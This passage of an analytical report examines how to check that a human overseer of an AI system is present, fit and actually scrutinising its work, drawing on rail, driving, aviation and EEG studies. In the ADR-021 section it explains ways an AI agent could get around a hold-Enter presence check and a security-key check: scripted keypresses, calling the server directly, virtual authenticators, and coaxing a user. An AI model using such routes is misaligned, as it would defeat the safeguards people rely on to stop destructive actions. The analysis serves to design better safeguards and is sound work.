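Prompts also become less effective with repetition. Mok, writing about driver safety devices on British railways, says that pressing the button "easily becomes a routine gesture" and that it detects neither microsleeps nor distraction. This is a judgment rather than a measured rate, but a driver who has ten seconds to respond to a light could nod off for five and still press the button in time. Drivers of partly automated cars may likewise learn to satisfy attention reminders out of habit while thinking about something else. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, adds that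 vigilance devices may be less effective on busy city lines, where drivers have a lot to do and trains run close together.

### When the machine can press the button

No system on a train presses the vigilance button for the driver, but an AI agent can often send a computer the same input as the person at the keyboard. A presence signal is therefore useful only if the agent cannot produce it.

*ADR-021*, a design record from a software project, describes a check for human presence. The software has a command that permanently erases a database, and an agent with instructions to "clean up" might run it. Passwords and confirmation prompts do not help, because the agent has the password and will answer yes. The program therefore requires someone to hold down the Enter key for three seconds. It checks for the key every half second and requires six positive checks in a row. If nobody presses anything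 for ten seconds, it cancels the command and prints a message telling any AI agent to ask its human to run the command instead.

The record compares this "live man switch" to a bank vault. An agent could fake the key press, but working out how would take it minutes to hours, and by then a person would have noticed. People completed the step in 5.2 seconds on average and succeeded 98 percent of the time, though the record doesn't say how many people were tested. The agent in the test only waited until time ran out, and the record gives no measurement of how long an agent would need to get past the switch.

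The estimate of minutes to hours was probably too generous from the start. A text terminal normally passes on only a stream of characters, not whether a key is down, so a held key appears as a repeated character. A short script that sends the Enter character several times a second would look much the same, and programmers have had tools for scripting terminal programs since the 1990s. Once somebody publishes such a script, later agents can reuse it. The switch also runs on the user's computer, so according to the record, an agent can avoid it by sending the erase command straight to the server. A vault's delay helps only if there is an alarm, and nothing in this design alerts anyone while the agent is trying.

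The switch is good evidence that an agent did not erase the database by running the command carelessly. According to the record, it is meant to prevent accidents, not to stop a determined attacker. But it works only while agents treat the prompt as a reason to stop, and an agent that has learned to finish tasks despite obstacles may try to get past it. The record's suggestion that later versions could check typing rhythm assumes that an AI's timing is perfectly regular. A script can add random delays, so that check would not work for long either.

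Web Authentication (WebAuthn), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard behind passkeys, can move the signal onto separate hardware. Its user presence test requires someone to interact with the device that holds the cryptographic key, usually by touching it. Its user verification test also requires the device to check a PIN, fingerprint or face. The device records each result as a single bit and signs the bits together with a code derived from the website's one-off challenge, so an attacker cannot alter them or reuse an old response.

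Suppose the treasurer's bank requires her to touch a small security key in her laptop's USB port before each payment. Her AI agent can fill in the form, request the signature and type her PIN if it has learned it, but it cannot touch the key. The presence bit is evidence that somebody touched the key, but it does not identify her, since anyone's finger will work. Verification narrows the possibilities to people who know the PIN or whose fingerprint or face is stored on the device, and the standard allows for several people sharing one device. Neither bit shows that she read the amount, and most security keys have no screen to display it.

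A touch on a security key should remain useful evidence for longer than the three-second key press, because getting better at operating a computer does not enable an agent to touch a physical object. However, the standard defines virtual authenticators for automated testing, which are programs that a developer can set to report presence and verification with nobody there. An agent with access to the treasurer's account might register similar software as her new security key, unless the bank requires attestation of the hardware, which websites do not request by default. Somebody could also build a small motor to touch the key. The person may be the most lasting weakness. *ADR-021* imagines an agent that promises its user a cake for holding down Enter, and the same trick could work with a security key.

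### Stopping an abandoned system

A presence condition is most useful for stopping a system that its overseer has left, but the designer still has to choose how often to check. Suppose the treasurer's agent sends two emails a minute to donors over an eight-hour day and stops unless she touches her security key every T minutes. She has to touch the key 480/T times a day, and if she leaves just after a touch, the agent can send up to 2T emails without her. Halving T therefore halves the maximum number of unattended emails but doubles the number of touches. Checking every 30 minutes takes 16 touches and allows up to 60 unattended emails. Checking every minute allows at most 2 but takes 480 touches, and she may start touching the key without thinking.

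Counting actions instead of minutes helps when an agent works at an uneven pace. If each touch allows 20 emails, the agent can send no more than 20 after the person leaves, however fast it works.

Some dangers call for a limit on the machine, regardless of who is operating it. A device that restricted the train's speed could have prevented the Waterfall accident whether or not the driver was conscious, and the Ministry listed such a device among the missing defences. *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), by Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, links one of the inquiry's recommendations to a project for automatic train protection, which can brake a train that is going too fast.

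The guard could also have stopped the train, because he had an emergency brake in his compartment. But he realised that the train was out of control only when it did not slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late. He was probably very tired, and his training had not taught him to recognise a speeding train or decide how to respond. Some guards were also reluctant to challenge drivers. A dead-man's pedal of his own might well have registered him as present all the way to the curve.

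## Fitness: whether the person is able to oversee, and what the AI should do if not

The guard at Waterfall was at his post but probably very tired, which no presence check could have detected. Fitness is the capacity to notice a problem, understand it and act on it, whether or not the overseer is using that capacity now. A rested treasurer who approves payments without reading them is fit but careless, and the section on scrutiny covers such cases.

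Some measures of fitness track impairment much more closely than others. A breath test measures alcohol, the cause of drunkenness, whereas drooping eyelids can have causes other than sleepiness. Brain and heart signals vary with so many things that software has to learn each person's patterns before it can estimate how hard they are working.

### Breath alcohol

An alcohol ignition interlock connects a breath tester to a car's ignition. The driver blows into the tester, which uses a fuel cell that reacts with alcohol to estimate the driver's blood alcohol. The engine starts only if the estimate is below a set level, usually 0.02 to 0.04 grams per decilitre, compared with a legal limit of 0.08 in most of the United States. The driver must also repeat the test at random intervals on the road. All but seven states require interlocks for at least some people convicted of drink-driving, according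 to *Mandating ignition interlocks* (2026) by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers.

Alcohol interlocks work well while they are on the car. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* (Voas, 2014) cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) in which interlocks reduced repeat offences by about 64 percent. AAA (2026), the American motoring association, puts the reduction at 70 percent compared with licence suspension alone. In the review *Motor Vehicle Safety*, the reductions found by single studies range from 15 to 69 percent. All but one of the evaluations that Voas covers found that the benefit ended when the device was removed.

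Teoh, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes*, counted the drunk drivers in fatal crashes in each state and quarter from 2001 to 2019, leaving out California because its rules varied by county. They compared these with drivers in fatal crashes that involved nobody impaired, since safer cars and changes in the amount of driving affect both groups. Laws that covered all offenders were associated with 26 percent fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes than no law, and laws that covered only repeat offenders with 9 percent fewer. Teoh and colleagues could not measure differences in police enforcement between states. They also suggest that some people may drink less before driving because they fear having to pay for an interlock, so the 26 percent is an estimate of the laws' effect rather than of how well the sensor works.

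The main weakness is that offenders can avoid the interlock. Voas reports that only 10 to 20 percent of them choose one over a short licence suspension. In a sample of New Mexico drivers who had one, police rearrested 1.9 percent for drink-driving in a different car, which accounted for 76 percent of all rearrests. A fitness test for an AI system's overseer has the same weakness. If the treasurer has to pass the test on her phone but can also approve payments from her laptop, she may use the laptop whenever she expects to fail.

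### Eyelids, gaze and steering

Car makers look for the effects of sleepiness because no breath test exists for it. One method uses a camera to find points around the driver's eye and divides the eye's height by its width. An open eye might be 9 pixels high and 30 wide, which gives a ratio of 0.3. If the lid droops until the eye is 3 pixels high, the ratio drops to 0.1. The software sounds an alarm if the ratio stays low. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) reports 92 percent accuracy for this method with an ordinary webcam and ten users. False alarms came mostly when users looked down or covered part of their face. But the users were typing at a computer, and the figure is for recognising closed eyes. A driver can be dangerously sleepy with open eyes, and the test gives little evidence of how often the software would detect that.

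Steering is easier to monitor because the car already records it. A sleepy driver tends to make fewer small corrections and more large, sudden ones. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Nakagama, Ishii and Yoshizoe, 2025) tested several methods of detecting drowsiness from vehicle data on one public dataset, and the best reached 88 percent accuracy. The comparison was made partly because some earlier studies seemed to have let data leak between training and testing. If the same drive supplies both, a model may score well by recognising the driver instead of the drowsiness. *Vision-Based Driver Drowsiness Monitoring* (2025) notes that changes in driving tend to appear late, often when the driver is already quite impaired.

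European law requires much lower performance than these laboratory figures. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the test for drowsiness warnings in motor vehicles that can exceed 70 kilometres per hour. Volunteers drive and usually rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("fighting sleep"). The system has to warn them by level 8, when they are making some effort to stay awake. It passes if its average sensitivity across at least ten volunteers is above 40 percent, or 35 percent on an open road, so a system that misses nearly six in ten drowsy episodes can still reach the market.

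An average can also hide large differences between people. A system that detected every episode in five volunteers and none in the other five would score 50 percent and pass. Manufacturers may instead use a second criterion, which requires the lower end of a 90 percent confidence interval to be above 20 percent. The Commission prefers this criterion because it favours systems that work for everybody. Neither criterion sets a limit on false alarms, though the regulation includes a general statement that designers should minimise errors.

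The Commission says it set a low bar because the technology is immature and the measurement is indirect. The system must also work without biometric information such as facial recognition, and the recommended inputs are steering and lane position. A low bar is reasonable for a warning, because a false alarm is only a beep and a missed episode leaves the driver no worse off than she would be without the system, unless she has come to rely on it. The same sensor would be a poor way to decide whether to let someone oversee an AI system, because most drowsy overseers could pass the check.

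Consumer ratings now put more pressure on manufacturers than the law does. Euro NCAP (2022), which rates cars for safety, asks manufacturers to document both how a car detects the driver's state and how it responds. Optalert, which sells drowsiness detection systems, says in *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* that Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol requires detection above level 7 at the latest. On a scale of whole numbers that means level 8, the same as in the regulation, although Optalert describes it as earlier. Optalert also objects to using the scale at all, because it measures how sleepy people feel and not how badly they drive. The objection is fair, although the company has an interest in selling a different measure.

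Accuracy on the first day can also be a poor guide to later use. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes ten volunteers who drove a Volvo that could steer itself within a lane and control its own speed. After a month with the system, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are IIHS's corrected figures, published after it found errors in its video coding. A trial that ended after the first day would have missed this change, though the sample was small and a driver with both hands off the wheel may still be able to drive.

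Automation can also remove the signal. When a car steers itself, the movements of the wheel are no longer evidence about the driver. According to *Vision-Based Driver Drowsiness Monitoring*, some studies have found that drivers are sleepier during automated driving than manual driving, so the steering measure may fail when it is most needed. Similarly, the more of the treasurer's typing an AI agent takes over, the less evidence her typing provides about whether she is tired.

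### Brain and heart signals

Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. People make mistakes when it is too high and become bored and inattentive when it is too low. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) measured workload in 12 student air traffic controllers using a realistic simulator in Toulouse. Each student wore a cap with nine electrodes and handled three minutes of light traffic and three of heavy traffic. Software learned to distinguish the two from the student's brain activity. It relied on theta waves at the front of the head, which tend to strengthen as a task gets harder, and alpha waves further back, which tend to weaken. After that, it averaged the readings over 30 seconds to classify the student's workload as high or low.

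On the calibration data, the software was right 75 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Suppose it catches 75 percent of overloaded moments and wrongly flags 25 percent of the others, and that a working controller is overloaded a tenth of the time. In 100 moments, it would flag 7.5 of the 10 overloaded ones and 22.5 of the other 90, so three flags in four would be false. The software also learned to recognise heavy traffic rather than overload itself, and an experienced controller might find the same traffic easy.

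Adding sensors helps, at least in the laboratory, where measures that combine pupil size and heart-rate variability have exceeded 90 percent accuracy (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026, *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*). But such results may not carry over to other people and other causes. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) compared existing datasets and found that the bodily signs of drowsiness differ significantly depending on its cause. A model trained on people who have lost a night's sleep may therefore do badly with people made drowsy by a dull task. Overseers of AI systems could easily be in either group, or both.

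### Should the AI do less or more?

When a sensor indicates that a person is unfit to oversee the AI, the system has to respond. The volatility index in *From Interpretation to Restraint* makes the AI do less when the person's physiological state is unstable. Research on adaptive automation, in which a machine's share of the work changes with the operator's condition, often supports having the machine do more when the operator is unfit.

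NASA's early work used both directions. Pope, Bartolome and Bogart (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, built a loop in which a person's brain activity determined how much of a set of tasks the machine performed. They tried several indices of how engaged the person was, and the best was

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Each term is the EEG's power in one frequency band. Beta waves are common in people who are alert, alpha waves in people who are relaxed and theta waves in people who are drowsy. If beta is 8, alpha 10 and theta 6 (in any unit), the index is 0.5. If the person drifts off and beta falls to 6 while alpha rises to 14, the index drops to 0.3.

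Under negative feedback, the machine gives work back to a person whose engagement index falls and takes work over when it rises, which should keep engagement steady. Positive feedback does the reverse, so a bored person gets even less to do and engagement should become unstable. Pope and colleagues ran both loops and preferred the index that showed these two patterns most strongly. This is good evidence that the index responds to changes in the task, but much weaker evidence about safety, because a person with a high index might still miss an emergency.

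An unfit overseer can be bored or overloaded, and the two call for opposite responses. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) addresses boredom and detachment in controllers of highly automated systems, while the Toulouse experiment dealt with overload. A single score for "unfit" would not show which response the person needs.

In Toulouse, a high reading changed the students' radar screen. The software hid non-critical alerts, removed aircraft that would not cross the student's sector, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and made collision warnings easier to notice. Each student did one scenario with this help available and one without. The help came on more often in heavy traffic (p = 0.04, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect), and the students reacted faster when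 it was available (p = 0.045). They did not rate their workload significantly lower (p = 0.068), although Aricò and colleagues later cite the ratings as confirmation.

These results are weaker than they look. Aricò and colleagues ran seven such tests and report no correction for multiple testing. A strict correction would require p to be below about 0.007, and none of the seven results is close to that. They also compared help triggered by the brain signal only with no help, so leaving the clearer display on throughout might have worked just as well, without electrodes. A better experiment would include a group that received the help at random times. The software never directed an aircraft, so the study does not support giving a machine more authority when a controller is overloaded.

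Automatic landing gives the machine more authority. Garmin's Autoland, which is available on some small aircraft, can choose an airport, fly there, land and stop without a pilot's help. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically when the pilot appears unresponsive. The extra authority is justified because an aircraft whose autopilot switches off while the pilot is unconscious will crash.

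A takeover can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Let p be the probability that the pilot really is incapacitated, a the chance that an automatic landing ends in a fatal crash, and f the same chance for a fit pilot. If an incapacitated pilot is certain to crash, taking over saves lives on average when

p × (1 − a) > (1 − p) × (a − f)

If a is one in 1,000 and f is one in 100,000, both invented values, this holds whenever p is above about one in 1,000. The machine can be the right choice even on weak evidence that the pilot is unconscious, and even if it is a hundred times more dangerous than a fit pilot, because an unconscious pilot is far more dangerous than the machine.

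### Estimating load from a submarine's own records

Conklin and colleagues propose a way to adjust an AI system to its overseer without body sensors, which they consider too invasive and fragile for a submarine watch. The overseer is a fire control technician, a sailor who runs the combat control system and would also monitor a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand networked devices. An AI system examines suspicious network events and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review. It produces far more than anyone can read, and many of the alerts come from harmless faults, so the technician learns to ignore them.

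The submarine already records its depth, the vessels around it, its manoeuvres and its communications. Simple rules use these records to estimate crew load and cyber exposure separately. They rate crew load as high if there is a torpedo in the water, or if the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. They rate it as low in deep water. Cyber exposure, the likelihood that somebody is attacking through an outside connection, rises whenever communications are active.

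The estimates of load and exposure can move in opposite directions. A crew that is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection has a high load but low exposure, so the AI can safely hold back minor alerts. High exposure lowers the threshold for escalating an alert, however busy the crew is. The AI then chooses one of four responses to each alert: deal with it alone and keep a record, show the technician the riskiest step in its reasoning, ask for a full review, or send the alert to a team on shore.

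Suppose the submarine is at periscope depth with its communications on, is tracking eight vessels and has manoeuvred once in the past hour. Its depth rates as a high load and the number of vessels as a medium one. Conklin and colleagues do not say how to combine different ratings, but taking the highest makes the overall load high. The active communications also raise the exposure. Two alerts arrive, one about outdated printer software and one about a possible connection to an attacker's computer. The AI records the printer alert and handles it without the technician. It shows the technician the most suspicious step behind the other alert, or sends that alert to shore while the submarine's communications are still on.

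An hour later the submarine is deep and silent, with three distant vessels on its display. The load is low, and the exposure is no longer elevated. If another alert about an attacker's computer arrives, the technician will have time to review the whole chain of reasoning, which matters more now that the shore team is out of reach.

The rules still need work because the text conflicts with the table of rules in two places. The text describes a routine communications window as a time of low load, but the table rates surfaced communications as medium and periscope depth as high. The text also says that the conditions that raise the load cut the submarine off from shore. In the table the opposite is usually true, since deep water lowers the load and cuts the connection.

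A more basic limitation is that the records measure the demands on the crew, not the condition of any one sailor. On a quiet watch in deep water at four in the morning, the estimated load would be low, so the AI would send the technician its longest reviews even though he might be half asleep. The records also would not distinguish a drunk or feverish technician from a healthy one.

Conklin and colleagues also recognise that an AI that hides alerts from a busy person can teach him to approve whatever it shows him. They would therefore keep every hidden alert for later audit and make the technician review a sample at regular intervals. They have not yet tested their central claim, that the submarine's records predict how well people review alerts, and call it "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". They say that if the records add nothing to the AI's own confidence scores, the proposal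 amounts to ordinary sorting of alerts by risk.

### Choosing the response

The pilot, the drunk driver and the tired treasurer need different responses because their situations differ in whether it is safe to stop and in whether the AI or the impaired person is the greater risk if the activity continues.

| | The AI is the greater risk | The impaired person is the greater risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is safe | Pause the AI until a fit person is available | Keep the person from operating the machine |
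| Stopping is dangerous | Hold to the last approved settings and call another person | Let the machine take over until it can stop safely |

The treasurer's agent belongs in the top left. In the earlier example, an alert overseer caught 80 percent of faulty transfers and a tired one caught 50 percent. If software responded to the treasurer's tiredness by letting the agent pay bills alone, nobody would catch any faulty transfers before the money left. Most payments can wait until morning, so the agent should wait or ask a colleague. An interlock belongs in the top right, since a parked car harms nobody. Once the car is moving, cutting the engine can be dangerous, so interlocks generally do not do this after a failed retest. Instead, they sound the horn or flash the lights, and record the failure.

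The hardest cases are those in which stopping is dangerous and the AI cannot be trusted alone. For example, an AI system might adjust a patient's drip under the supervision of a nurse who has been awake for 24 hours. Cutting off the drug could kill the patient, and so could letting the AI change the dose freely. The safest course is usually to keep the last dose that a fit person approved and call another nurse, but this works only while the patient's condition stays the same. Similarly, a partly automated car with a sleeping driver cannot be relied on to finish the journey, but it may be able to slow down and pull over.

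The designer also has to decide whether the person can overrule the reading. A pilot can cancel an automatic landing by switching off the autopilot. This is fairly safe because an unconscious pilot cannot press the button, so pressing it is some evidence of fitness. A drunk driver can still press a button, so an override would make an alcohol interlock useless. Tiredness is more like drunkenness, because an exhausted treasurer can still insist that she is fine. A second person is better placed to overrule the sensor for her, as long as the treasurer can always stop the agent herself.

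## Scrutiny: whether the person has examined the AI's work and noticed its errors

A rested, sober overseer can still approve bad work. Scrutiny is evaluation that could reveal a fault if there were one. It differs from attention, which is what the overseer's mind is on, and from activity, which is what an observer can see her doing. The treasurer might spend five minutes comparing the agent's payment form with the builder's invoice, line by line. She is attentive and active, but the form matches the invoice, so the comparison can't reveal that the charity paid the same bill last week. She could find the earlier payment in ten seconds by checking last week's bank statement.

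A sensor that measures how hard the treasurer is looking does not measure whether she is looking at the right thing. It might still be useful if people who look hard also tend to find the faults. A recent experiment with programmers lets us check whether they do.

### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) began *Looks Fine to Me* by interviewing 12 regular AI users. Several had accepted work without examining it and realised this only when something went wrong. One pointed out that a long exchange with an agent can still be mindless if the user only replies "yes", "no" or that something didn't work. Short prompts were just as ambiguous, since they could come from a careless user or an efficient one.

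The main study gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. Before handing in a task, they had to get the code past automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality. The researchers controlled the agent's code so that it was correct in two tasks, had a blatant defect in two others and had a silent defect in the remaining two. The blatant defects failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem, while the silent defects passed.

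One silent defect was in a program that added up what each member of an organisation owed. The program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge of 50 and a refund of 50, because the program would return 50 instead of 0. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the defect, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, though that is a sensible test.

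Participants made 71 usable attempts at tasks with silent defects and fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39 percent.

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic extra checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
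| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35. (Participants made two of the 28 fixes without such evidence, at least one of them by reading the code.) The most common unproductive checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a similar habit among experienced developers, who assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic tests of individual parts).

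Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But participants gave these ratings after each task, so anyone who had found a defect already had a reason to feel thorough.

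After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent, although they were no more likely to make extra checks (92 percent of attempts in the first round and 91 percent in the second). They were better at choosing the checks and interpreting the results. In the first round, 15 attempts produced evidence of the defect, and participants recognised it in 11 of them. In the second, 20 attempts produced evidence, and participants recognised the defect in 19. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but a monitor that recorded only whether people were checking would have shown almost no change.

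More skilled programmers also fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A blatant defect may have made participants more careful for a short time. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a blatant one, but in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

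### Heart, breathing and gaze

Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing. If scrutiny produces measurable changes in the body, the readings should differ between the attempts that fixed the defect and those that did not. None of the watch's heart or breathing measures reliably separated successful attempts from failures, or correct code from defective code. Signs of physiological arousal declined gradually over the session, probably because people were getting used to the laboratory.

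This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers averaged each measure over a whole task. Suppose a participant's heart speeds up by 10 beats per minute for 15 seconds when she spots something odd. Over a six-minute task, that raises her average by only 10 × 15/360, or about 0.4 beats per minute, which would be very hard to detect. The glasses also had a pulse sensor, but its signal was too noisy to use. With 36 people and two silent defects each, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The tasks were short, and one participant said the stakes felt low, so somebody approving a change to a hospital's software might react more strongly.

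The gaze results looked better at first. The eye alternates between fixations, when it rests on a point, and saccades, when it jumps to another. In attempts that fixed the defect, participants made fewer fixations per minute (147, against 167 in the others) and fewer, shorter saccades. This would fit careful readers moving their eyes slowly over the code.

But some people's eyes may move less than others', and those people may also be better programmers. The 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed the other allow a fairer comparison, because each can be compared with themselves. For them, the differences in saccades were no longer statistically significant, and the difference in fixations reversed, with about seven more per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it. A rule based on the pooled fixation figures would therefore have tended to give the wrong result for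 these participants.

### Time on task and time without typing

Two cruder measures did better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on attempts that fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those that did not. They were not typing for 62 percent of the time in successful attempts, against 43 percent in unsuccessful ones. The typing difference should remain significant after a strict correction for the study's 21 keyboard and cursor measures (p was below 0.001, and the correction would require about 0.002). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people who stop typing may be reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. An activity monitor that treated an idle keyboard as a sign of neglect would penalise them.

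The average time without typing differs by 1.29 standard deviations between successful and failed attempts. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 74 percent of each group correctly. About 21 of the 28 successful attempts would pass, but so would about 11 of the 43 failures, so about a third of the attempts that passed would still contain the defect. This estimate is optimistic because the cut-off is set after seeing the results.

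The time measure has a more basic problem, because it ran until the participant handed in the task and so included time spent repairing the defect. If someone spots a mistake after four minutes and spends another five fixing it, only the first four minutes are evidence of how carefully they looked. Part of the difference between 10.8 and 5.8 minutes is therefore probably an effect of finding the defect rather than a cause of it. Typing patterns may have the same problem, because a participant who asks the agent for a repair has to wait for it.

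Time also means different things in different tasks. Of the six programs, participants spent the least time on the one that ignored refunds, 6.1 minutes on average, but they fixed its silent defect most often, in 9 of 12 attempts. Another program was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but its silent defect also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on this program on average and fixed the defect in only 1 of 12 attempts. Anyone who judged the work by time spent would have trusted the timetable program more than the refund program.

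### Why a minimum time could stop working

A company might still be tempted to require a minimum review time. Suppose that 100 people approve an agent's work, but only 40 of them scrutinise it. Of those who scrutinise it, 32 take more than eight minutes, compared with 6 of those who do not. A long review is then good evidence of scrutiny, because 32 of the 38 long reviews, or 84 percent, involved scrutiny.

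The company now disables the approve button for the first eight minutes. All 100 reviews become long, even when the reviewer spends the time doing something else. If nobody changes how they check, only 40 of the 100 long reviews are careful, the same proportion as among all reviews before the rule. Review time was informative because careful people chose to take longer, and the rule removes that choice. Time without typing would also stop being informative if the company required it, since anyone can stop typing without checking the work.

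The delay might also lead some people to check properly, because they have to wait anyway. In the invented example, the rule would be worthwhile if it made enough of the 60 careless reviewers careful to justify the time everybody else wasted. The company could test whether the delay improves checking by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers' times would no longer help to answer that question, because everyone has to wait.

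### How the brain responds to a mistake

Body signals may register the moment when someone notices an error better than they register the work that leads up to it. The best-known such signal is the error-related potential, a change in the brain's electrical activity that follows a perceived mistake. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues) reports that it appears when a person recognises an error, consciously or unconsciously, even if someone else made it. It has a similar shape in different people, with a short negative peak, a short positive peak and a longer negative tail. Researchers can usually detect it within half a second of the person seeing the error.

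*Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) notes that the positive part of the brain response follows only sometimes, and that most research on the response concerns mistakes in people's own movements. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes the response as automatic and involuntary, so an overseer can supply it without stopping to press anything.

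The response is small compared with the rest of what an EEG picks up, including blinks and muscle movements. To find it, software needs the exact time at which the person saw the possible mistake. It then compares the EEG from the next fraction of a second with earlier recordings of the person seeing correct and incorrect actions.

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues built a system of this kind for Baxter, an industrial robot with two arms. The participant sat facing the robot, between two objects, and a light showed which object was correct. Baxter then chose at random, with a 70 percent chance of being right, and moved its arm sideways to indicate its choice. A switch under the arm registered when it began to move. The software recorded the next 800 milliseconds of brain activity, kept the signals from nine of the 48 electrodes, and took about 30 milliseconds or less to check them for an error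 response. If there was one, Baxter reached for the other object.

The designers also had to decide how strong a signal should count as an error. They chose the threshold that minimised

cost = √[0.7 × (1 − sensitivity)² + 0.3 × (1 − specificity)²]

where specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. The larger weight on sensitivity reflects their view that missing a robot's error, which could injure someone, is worse than correcting a robot that was right.

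The brain signal was detectable but weak. When Salazar-Gomez and colleagues reanalysed the recordings from these sessions with more data and no time limit, the software classified 64.2 percent of trials correctly, compared with a chance level of 56.5 percent, which they found by shuffling the labels. Performance during the live sessions was lower. The results cover only four of the five people who took part in the live sessions, because the fifth was meditating.

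Baxter was right 70 percent of the time on its own. When there are two objects to choose from, the robot's final choice is right exactly when the software classifies the trial correctly. At 64 percent accuracy, the robot would therefore have done slightly worse with the corrections than without them. The same signal would have helped more if the robot had been wrong more often, or if its errors did much more harm than unnecessary corrections.

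People reacted more strongly when the robot misread them. When Baxter chose correctly but then switched to the wrong object because of a false detection, the average response was about twice as large as the response to a wrong first choice. Later analysis classified these reactions with 86.5 percent accuracy, against 58.4 percent by chance. A working robot would not know in advance whether its first choice had been correct, so the accuracy for both cases together is more relevant. That was 74.0 percent, against 58.2 percent by chance. A second reaction could let the person undo a mistaken correction, although the robot did not use it in these experiments.

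### Combining the brain with the hand

DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues gave the brain signal a smaller role in *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*. A light again showed the participant which of three targets was correct, this time on a mock aircraft body, and Baxter then moved a power drill towards one of them. If the software detected an error response, the robot stopped and prompted the participant for help. The participant then moved the selection left or right by bending their wrist, which electrodes on the forearm detected. The participant could also interrupt with a gesture at any time, even if the software had detected no error response.

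The seven participants had no training, and the software learned from other people's recordings, so each could start at once. Many earlier systems had to be adjusted for each user. The robot's first choice was right in 69.5 percent of trials, and its final choice in 97.3 percent.

This is a large improvement, but most of it probably came from the participants' wrist movements. Each of the two brain classifiers had an area under the curve of about 0.70. This is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct action, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Averaging the two classifiers raised the score slightly. A classifier of that quality could not produce 97 percent accuracy on its own, but a participant who could see the right target could correct any error it missed with a flick of the wrist.

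The brain signal did not clearly save time either. Trials in which it stopped the robot and the participant chose a new target took 8.2 seconds longer on average than trials with no intervention. Trials in which the participant interrupted by gesture alone took 5.6 seconds longer. The signal might still stop the drill sooner, which matters more than total time if the drill is moving toward someone's hand.

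### Brain responses as a reward

Newer work uses the error response to train a system instead of stopping it. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down without hitting other objects. Software estimated the probability p that a brain recording contained an error response, and the arm received a reward of

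r = 1 − p

in addition to its ordinary rewards for success and penalties for collisions. If p was 0.8, the brain's contribution was only 0.2.

Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of attempts. An arm with only the ordinary rewards never succeeded, and one with a detailed, hand-written reward succeeded in 54 percent. The brain signal helped even though the software was only 70 to 90 percent accurate for most people and just above chance for some. Kim and colleagues call the result comparable to that of the detailed reward, which is generous given the gap of 15 percentage points.

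During training, the researchers replayed recordings from 12 people who had earlier watched a real robot do something else. Nobody watched the simulated arm itself. To choose which recordings to replay, a program presumably first had to determine when the arm was making a mistake. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that an arm can learn from a noisy error signal, but not that a person watching it would have noticed the same mistakes.

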